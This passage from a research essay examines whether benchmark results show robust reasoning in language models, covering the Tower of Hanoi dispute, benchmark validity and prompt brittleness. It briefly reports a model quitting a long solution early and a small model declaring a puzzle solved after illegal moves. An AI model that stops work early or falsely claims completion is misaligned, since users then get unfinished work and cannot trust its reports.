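A further experiment helps separate the two readings. Yun and colleagues first trained the embedding layer on simple RAVEN puzzles, then on two more complex layouts. With only 80 examples of a new layout, the model did about as well as one trained from scratch on all 8,000. But training first on simple puzzles with randomly shuffled answers helped nearly as much. Shuffled answers can't teach a rule, so most of the benefit must have come from familiarity with the words and symbols. This only partly supports the first reading, because the 80 later examples had correct answers and could have taught the model something about the rule. A more direct test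 would be to repeat the training on a model whose later layers contain random numbers. If that model also became accurate, the embedding layer must be able to learn the task largely by itself.

Yun and colleagues then trained a new image reader from scratch for the same frozen language layers. On ACRE, the model averaged 93.2% when each object arrived as a separate picture and 75.1% when the whole scene arrived as one image. This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that picking out the objects is a large part of the problem. Even with better input, though, the model scored 17.3% on words for relations in MEWL, a word-learning test where guessing among the five options would give 20%.

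Whichever reading is right, the model was not robust to these formats before part of it was retrained, and most users can't do that for every new task. But the experiment shows that a score near chance doesn't prove that a model lacks the means to solve the puzzle.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A model may read a puzzle correctly and know how to solve it, yet still fail because the answer is long. This possibility is central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

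The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the solver moves the top nine to the middle peg, then the largest to the third peg, then the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The number of disks is a parameter, because the same procedure works for any tower.

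In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. All the models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened from about seven or eight disks. Close to that point, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had not reached the token limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference.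 Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

### How small errors add up

Small errors add up over a long list of moves just as they do over the cells of a large grid. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, its chance of completing a ten-disk tower without a mistake is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

The table gives the same chance for other towers and other levels of accuracy.

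| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A sudden collapse is weak evidence of poor reasoning. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy still falls abruptly once a puzzle passes a certain size. They hypothesize that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were really reasoning, and collapse if it were matching patterns. But a model that follows the Tower of Hanoi procedure and makes a mistake on 1% of its moves would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk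 puzzles. Utsho and colleagues use the same formula, per-move accuracy raised to the power of the number of moves, to explain why long puzzles are difficult.

A constant rate of slips doesn't fit Apple's results either. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake at about move 40. If half the attempts had failed by then at a constant rate, the models would have completed only 58% of five-disk towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The size of the tower seems to have affected how accurately the model made each move, which shouldn't happen if it was reliably following one procedure.

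### Token limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised several objections to the study, the first being that the models ran out of tokens. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and 12 disks is the most that would fit into 64,000. Since the models failed well before that, Lawsen revised the argument to suggest that they chose to stop early. In another person's replication, one model had stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

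Stopping early can't explain most of the failures Shojaee and colleagues describe. A model that stops early produces a correct but incomplete list of moves. Apple's simulator instead found wrong moves, typically within the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten disks.

Lawsen's second objection was clearly right: with a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version, and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution takes only 11 moves. Length can't explain failures that early, because a model that got each move right 76% of the time would still solve an 11-move puzzle 5% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in a row on the Tower of Hanoi.

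Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token sampling caused the failures. They had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier than with sampling on the Tower of Hanoi. This rules out bad luck in sampling but not slips, because the most likely token can itself be wrong.

Finally, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two others did so with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The solution has 32,767 moves, so a short program has to generate them with a correct procedure, and the models could supply one. They may have remembered it, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. A puzzle with newly invented rules would test more fairly whether a model can work out a procedure itself.

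### Retests with smaller steps and solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had just reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Performance was worse when two copies of the model took turns, with problems starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

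Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output length was not the only problem. Their result is evidence against a simple token limit as the cause, but splitting the answer into pieces doesn't reduce the number of moves the model has to get right. Solving eight disks still takes 255 correct moves, so accumulated slips could also have caused these failures.

When tested only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the models in the Apple study. It reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three.

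The larger puzzle has an easy solution. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time, so everyone is always with their own agent. With 100 pairs, that takes 99 trips across and 98 back, or 197 moves. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works, and the pairs have to be split up in the right order. So Gemini could carry out a long procedure if it was simple and repetitive, and its difficulties with the smaller puzzle more likely lay in finding a solution.

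### Testing execution on its own

An experimenter can remove the need for models to plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words, then gave them words from it and had them keep a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the models only have to look up numbers and add them.

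Without written reasoning, most of the open-weight models had near-perfect accuracy on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' own earlier mistakes caused part of the decline. When they planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more new errors, and larger models were equally affected. The planted errors did not affect reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models.

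Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly in a single answer at least 80% of the time. Reasoning models could handle much longer lists.

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s* depends on its accuracy per step, *p*:

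*H* ≈ ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

By this formula, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right. At that rate, it would complete a ten-disk tower about 90% of the time if a Hanoi move is no harder for it than a lookup and an addition. This estimate may be too high, because a model can add numbers in any order but has to make Hanoi moves in sequence.

*LEAD* (2026) applies the same idea to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model must write down the position after every move. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but lost track of the pieces.

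### Is failing to carry out a procedure a failure of reasoning?

Sinha and colleagues argue that weak reasoning isn't the cause, because a model that follows the right plan for many steps evidently knows the plan. Shojaee and colleagues disagree. They argue that following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one, so a model that fails even when given the instructions seems to lack something basic. They compare a model using a program to a student using software in an integration exam. The software gives the right answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method.

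A person who makes one slip while adding a thousand numbers still understands addition, but an example in *BeyondBench* (2025) looks worse than a slip. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made the first 22 moves of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although seven disks need at least 127 moves. Reasoning includes detecting that a result is impossible, which the model failed to do.

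A model that can solve the puzzle with five disks but not ten is not robust to that change, whatever the cause. But the failure is weak evidence that the model never understood the rule. The remedy also depends on the cause. Writing and running a program can help a model that understands the puzzle but makes slips, but a model that misunderstands the puzzle will write the wrong program.

### Was the changed task harder?

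Even a model that reasons well should lose some accuracy when a task gets harder. Before attributing a drop in accuracy to fragility, an experimenter has to show that the changed task is about as hard as the original, or measure how much harder it is for people.

Human scores can change how we interpret a drop in model scores. Shojaee and colleagues report that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while human contestants did better. The human improvement suggests that the 2025 problems weren't harder, so Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training. The comparison isn't perfect, because different students take the exam each year.

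A simple way to allow for difficulty is to subtract the human drop in score from the model's drop. If a model falls from 80% to 60% and people fall from 90% to 70%, both lose 20 points and the variant is probably just harder. If people fall only to 88%, the model has lost 18 points more. Human data of this kind settled one dispute over letter strings, when students did about as well with a shuffled alphabet as with the ordinary one. The method works poorly if people score close to 100% on both versions. A harder task may then slow them down without lowering their score, so it would help to record how long they take.

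People and models also need to receive the task in the same form. If people see pictures while models read digits, the comparison mixes the effect of the format with the difference between people and models.

River Crossing shows that a puzzle's size can't replace these checks. Lawsen adds that solution length is also a poor guide to difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the shortest solution in Blocks World. The Apple prompt asked for the shortest solution even though the simulator accepted any correct one, so a model that followed the instructions took on a harder problem than the simulator required.

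For some changes, experimenters can balance difficulty by writing two versions of each task and choosing at random which one to call the original. Any difference in difficulty then averages out over many tasks. This works for new numbers or colours, but not for base 9, which is always less familiar than base 10.

### Causes and controls

Several causes can contribute to the same drop in performance, so a single control rarely establishes whether weak reasoning is responsible. The case for weak reasoning becomes stronger as an experiment rules out more of the other causes.

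| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Run the unaltered task several times | Scores vary as much without the change as with it | The variants do clearly worse than repeated runs of the original |
| Misunderstood instructions | Ask an easy question that depends on the new convention | The model gets the easy question wrong | The model answers it correctly but still fails the task |
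| Poor perception | Supply an accurate description of each grid | Accuracy recovers, so the model had misread the grid | Accuracy stays low, so the problem lies in inferring or applying the rule |
| Unfamiliar input format | Present the same task in several formats, or train only the input layer | Accuracy recovers, though training may have taught part of the task | Accuracy stays low in every format |
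| Answer too long | Ask for a program or another short answer | The short answer is correct, though the model may have memorized a well-known program | The short answer is wrong too |
| Accumulated slips | Supply the procedure and test single moves from correct positions | Single moves are as accurate as in small puzzles, so the errors come from length | Single moves are less accurate, so the change made each step harder |
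| Impossible or ambiguous variant | Solve each variant with a program and check that people agree on the answer | No solution exists, or people give different answers | One clear answer exists |
| Harder variant | Test people on both versions in the same form as the model | People lose about as much accuracy as the model | People stay accurate, so the model is more fragile than they are |

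## When does a benchmark score support a claim about general reasoning?

High scores need as much scrutiny as failures. If a model solves 90% of 120 hidden ARC tasks, we know how well it did on those tasks. The claim that it reasons well in general is much broader, and each step towards it needs an assumption that the score can't support.

### From a score to a claim

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out the conditions that must hold for benchmark scores to support different inferences. The table applies their approach to this model.

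| Step | Claim | Assumption | Evidence against the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the score to similar tasks | The model solves about 90% of new tasks of the same kind | The test tasks were new to the model, represent the wider set and are numerous enough | Signs that tasks leaked, or a very small test set |
| From similar tasks to changed variants | It still solves about 90% when colours, sizes or encodings change | Its method doesn't depend on those parameters | A large drop on the variants |
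| From grid puzzles to other domains | It reasons well about law or medicine, for example | The puzzles and the other domain require the same ability, and the model can use it in both | Poor results in the other domain |

A score of 90% on 120 ARC tasks has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the model's accuracy on similar tasks is probably between 85% and 95%. That calculation treats the tasks as a random sample, but nobody has a list of all possible puzzles to sample from, so strictly speaking the result applies only to tasks that ARC's designers would write and select in the same way.

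Experiments have often contradicted the assumption that a model that does well on a task will also do well on changed versions of it. For example, GPT-4 was less accurate at addition in base 9 than in base 10.

Benchmark scores can sometimes support a more modest claim about how models rank. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a collection of photographs that long served as a leading test of image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore a more reliable guide to which model is better than to how accurate a model will be on other photographs. Rankings may be less stable for abstract reasoning, since in PotARCin the order of the models changed when they had to use each rule in five ways.

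Different descriptions of a skill can also fit the same scores. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, "good at reasoning" and "good at puzzles with coloured grids" both fit a high ARC score. Researchers can distinguish between them by testing the model on a different kind of task, but not by adding more grid puzzles.

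Reynolds's main point is that evidence for each step of an argument doesn't automatically support the whole argument. Suppose one study finds that a model at maximum reasoning effort solves 90% of hidden ARC tasks, and another finds that the same model at low effort loses no accuracy when colours change in much easier puzzles. Both results may be sound, but neither shows that the model can solve recoloured ARC tasks. To show that, someone would have to recolour the hidden tasks and test the model on them at maximum effort.

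### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test has low construct validity if people can pass it by remembering answers, or fail it because they can't read the instructions.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks handle this problem. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 articles that introduced a suitable benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each benchmark measured and how. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

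| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of abilities with several competing definitions or no clear one. These percentages are approximate because the coding required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

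Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the set of word problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They recommend adding reworded questions to check for known weaknesses of language models.

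The choice of questions can also hide a lack of robustness. Bean and colleagues note that an exam without calculators, such as the AIME, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on such an exam would not predict how accurately the model works with larger numbers, even if every question were new.

One way to check construct validity is to compare how different tests rank models. Two reasoning tests should rank them similarly, and a reasoning test should agree less closely with a knowledge test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks for this comparison. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another.

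Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. They predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, first by giving it one ability score for a pair of benchmarks, then by giving it a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The data gave no reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as different abilities.

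Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared score format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Most of this effect seems to come from benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because they share a score format, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a shared ability.

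### Does high accuracy bring robustness?

Scores can still be evidence about robustness. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive | 97% |
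| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 92% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from many subjects | 76% |
| RewardBench | Judge which answer to a prompt is better | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions | 61% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 45% |

They presented every question in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The noise replaced spaces with another character or added random characters at both ends of the prompt. None of these changes altered the right answer. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

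Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across the models and datasets. On IMDB, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the models gave the same answer all 24 times on 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, since it should improve as models master more tasks.

Part of this relationship arises because accuracy was averaged over the same 24 versions, so a high average already reflects robustness. If a model averages 97% overall and gets every question right in one version, it still averages 96.9% in the other 23, so its average drop can be at most about three points.

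An error rate of 3% does not guarantee high consistency, because the errors could be spread thinly, with one wrong answer on each of 72 questions out of 100. The model would then be consistent on only 28. The consistency of 81% to 94% on IMDB therefore means that the errors were concentrated on a few questions.

High accuracy on the original questions alone is much weaker evidence of general reasoning. It only limits how far accuracy can fall when the questions change, to 97 points for a model that scores 97% and 20 points for one that scores 20%. Most benchmark scores provide only this weaker evidence, since they come from one version of each question.

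Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare their results with a random baseline. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each version of a question correctly would get all 24 versions right on 48% of questions. The real models were far more consistent, but this baseline is easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard.

Two models with similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

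A model can also give consistent answers that are mostly wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues draw on ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how much a model's score on a question varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust of 14 models, with a robustness score of 63%, but its accuracy was only 4%.

The study supports the conclusion that an open-weight model that does very well on a task across several wordings will probably also do well after other small changes to the prompt. This is narrower than the study's title suggests. The researchers did not test closed models or changes that alter the answer, such as new numbers or the switch to base 9, on which GPT-4 did very badly.

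A stable average score is also not enough to support a claim about general reasoning, because it can hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds examined published results from an experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the median change in average score was about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, while the average change per question had a median of 6.8 points. The average scores changed less because improvements on some questions cancelled out declines on others.

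### Why do scores rise together?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

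This agreement is why Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The method assumes this single scale from the start, but Epoch AI found that it fits the scores well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores without assuming a single scale. It uses principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This component captured about half of the variance. A second, much weaker component was highest for Anthropic's Claude models, which did well at carrying out tasks on a computer but less well at vision and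 advanced mathematics.

The common factor helps predict scores. If we know only that one model scores much higher than another on ARC, we should expect it to score higher on a new reasoning benchmark too, though the reason is harder to identify.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the tasks require unrelated skills, but developers train models on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a model's performance on a task it wasn't trained for could be very different. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

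Release dates can also make the correlation look stronger. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Released | Puzzles | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 30% |
| B | 2023 | 30% | 20% |
| C | 2026 | 80% | 90% |
| D | 2026 | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, the correlation between puzzle and coding scores is 0.95, but within each year, the model that is better at puzzles is worse at coding. The high correlation shows only that developers improved both skills between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI similarly warns about benchmarks that cover models from many years.

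*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even stronger common factor, which explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models began to appear. This could mean that models are becoming more specialized, but the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can't produce more than three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

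Krakauer compares the debate with an older one about human intelligence. Since 1904, psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They still disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes this or the common statistical factor only summarizes the overlap between many abilities.

Even a perfect correlation would not show how much accuracy drops on changed variants. If every model lost 20 points when the colours changed, the correlation between original and changed scores would still be 1. A common factor describes differences between models, so it does not measure robustness, which depends on how each model's accuracy changes when the tasks are altered.

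### How exposure weakens a high score

How much a high score should raise our confidence depends on how easily a model that isn't robust could have achieved it. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose a model is either robust, so that its skill survives changes to the tasks, or narrow, so that it does well only on familiar versions. Before seeing the score, we consider both equally likely. A robust model has a 90% chance of scoring highly, and a narrow model has a chance *q*. After a high score, the probability that the model is robust is

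(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *q*)

All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Chance that a narrow model scores highly (*q*) | Probability of robustness after a high score | Probability of robustness after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If narrow models rarely do well on the test, a high score is strong evidence of general reasoning. But if they do well 60% of the time, the same score might raise our confidence that a model reasons generally only from 50% to 60%.

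Exposure to similar tasks raises *q*. A narrow model that has never seen an ARC puzzle will probably fail, but one that has practised on a million generated puzzles may succeed on hidden ones. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, say that they can't tell whether higher ARC scores reflect better reasoning, contamination or optimization for the benchmark. Nobody outside the company can estimate *q* well for a commercial model, because the training data are secret.

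How much confidence a high score justifies also depends on how likely we thought the model was to be robust before seeing it. If we initially gave the model only a 20% chance of being robust, a high score would raise this to 82% with *q* at 5%, but only to 27% with *q* at 60%.

A second test helps if a narrow model would probably fail it. Suppose the model also keeps its accuracy when the experimenter recolours and enlarges the puzzles, which a robust model would do 90% of the time and a narrow one 20% of the time. If the two results are independent for each kind of model, our confidence that the model is robust rises from 60% to 87%. A second set of ordinary grid puzzles would add much less, because the practice that helped a narrow model pass the first set would probably help it pass the second.

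These probabilities concern robustness to changed puzzles, not reasoning in other domains. If we were 95% sure that a model was robust to changed puzzles, and thought a model with that robustness had a 50% chance of reasoning well about law, we would be 47.5% sure that the model was robust and also reasoned well about law.

### What does one failure show?

A single failure can refute a claim that has no exceptions. For example, one wrong answer on a clear, recoloured version disproves the claim that a model can always apply "remove the top and bottom objects", whatever the colours. Few people need a claim that strong. A more useful one might be that the model solves at least 95% of such versions. A single failure hardly counts against that, because a model with exactly 95% accuracy would make at least one mistake in 20 attempts 64% of the time. Four or more mistakes would be much stronger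 evidence against the claim, since such a model would make that many less than 2% of the time.

A model that solves all 20 versions of a task in a test might still fail often on other versions, because a model with 86% accuracy would solve all 20 about 5% of the time.

However, one correct answer may be enough to show that a model can do a task at all, because a model is very unlikely to fill a 90-cell grid correctly by chance. It may still have used a shortcut. One failure proves little, since the model might succeed on the next attempt. Bean and colleagues cite a study that repeated its tests many times and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave. The models were able to solve the tasks but unlikely to do so on any one attempt.

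Fragility on a hard task also doesn't mean a model is fragile on every task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make this argument, and their IMDB results support it.

Even if many models fail at a task, this may not show that later models will fail too. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 competition to predict outcomes in the lives of American teenagers, such as their school grades and whether their families would face hardship. Researchers submitted 160 models, and the best score for any outcome was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. To conclude from this that life outcomes are unpredictable, one would have to show that the models were varied enough, that they had enough data and that the survey had measured the relevant facts.

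Claims that language models can't do a certain kind of reasoning must meet similar requirements. The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were good evidence about the models at that time, but GPT-6 Astra's results six months later showed that the scores did not reflect a lasting limit.

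## Do deployed systems stay accurate when their tasks change?

Most people use language models for tasks such as answering customers, writing code or looking up symptoms, and the wording and data formats in those tasks change all the time. Researchers study the effects by adding noise to benchmark questions, testing complete agents (models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps), or observing people using a model. It is harder to tell what caused a failure in tests that are closer to real use.

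### Noise in the prompt

A program can add noise to thousands of test questions in minutes, and many such tests exist. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) list eleven earlier tools and studies in *Brittlebench*. They altered the text of each question in eight existing benchmarks in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of their eight models lost on the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

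| Change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, extra spaces, words run together | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added context | A persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

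These figures are for the most damaging change in each group, so a typical change does less harm. Typos alone cost Claude Opus 4.5 only about two points on MMLU, the set of exam questions. (One of the six benchmarks is a collection of science questions called ARC, which has nothing to do with Chollet's puzzles.)

A typo can make a question impossible to answer, which would make the test unfair. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

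Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive to noise as smaller ones, but their own averages are less clear. Across the four kinds of change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points, the least of the eight models, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.5, the most. GPT-5 lost 5.1 points, more than Qwen3-32B, but it ran with minimal reasoning. The models normally had to answer the multiple-choice questions with just a letter, so the results mostly describe quick answers. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step only slightly reduced its average drop for three of the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

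#### How Brittlebench defines brittleness

The benchmark also has a measure that does not depend on average accuracy alone. Let *Y* be 1 if a model answers one version of a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of *Y* over all questions and versions has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = *V*(item) + *V*(prompt)

*V*(item) comes from some questions being harder than others, and *V*(prompt) comes from different results on different versions of the same question. Brittleness is *V*(prompt) as a share of the total.

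The start of this report described two models with 60% accuracy. Model A always succeeds or always fails on a given rule, so its brittleness is zero. Model B has the same chance of success on every variant, so its brittleness is close to 100%. Romanou and colleagues found brittleness of around 50% for most open-weight models and more than 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

They treat their figures as upper limits because they ran each version only once, so some of the brittleness they measure may be random variation between runs. Brittleness is also a share rather than an amount, so a model that gets 99% of answers right, with its few errors scattered across the questions, would have a brittleness close to 100% even though noise could hardly lower its accuracy.

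Noise can change which model looks best. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though a case counts if even one of the 15 possible pairs of models trades places. Quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the order most.

It is hard to say how often users would meet these problems. People make typos, including several at once. When Romanou and colleagues made two changes to a prompt at once, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by as much as 45%. But few people wrap a question in stray quotation marks, and a company can remove those before the text reaches the model.

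### Repeated success in agents

An agent has more ways to fail than a model answering one question, since it has to choose tools, read what they return and decide what to do next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

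They ran every task five times without changing it. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that correctly grants the same refund in all five runs scores 1 for consistency. One that grants it in four runs scores 0.36, and one that grants it in three scores 0.04. An agent that decided by coin flip would average 0.2. Consistency was low for all 15 models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

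Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, and so vary more. A simpler explanation for some of this is that the formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails all five times, so a weak model can look consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

#### Did the agents cope with change?

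For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 65% gives 0.81.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | A tool times out or returns an error | Most models kept nearly all their accuracy |
| Data formats | A database calls a field "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" and gives a time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00 | Most models kept nearly all their accuracy |
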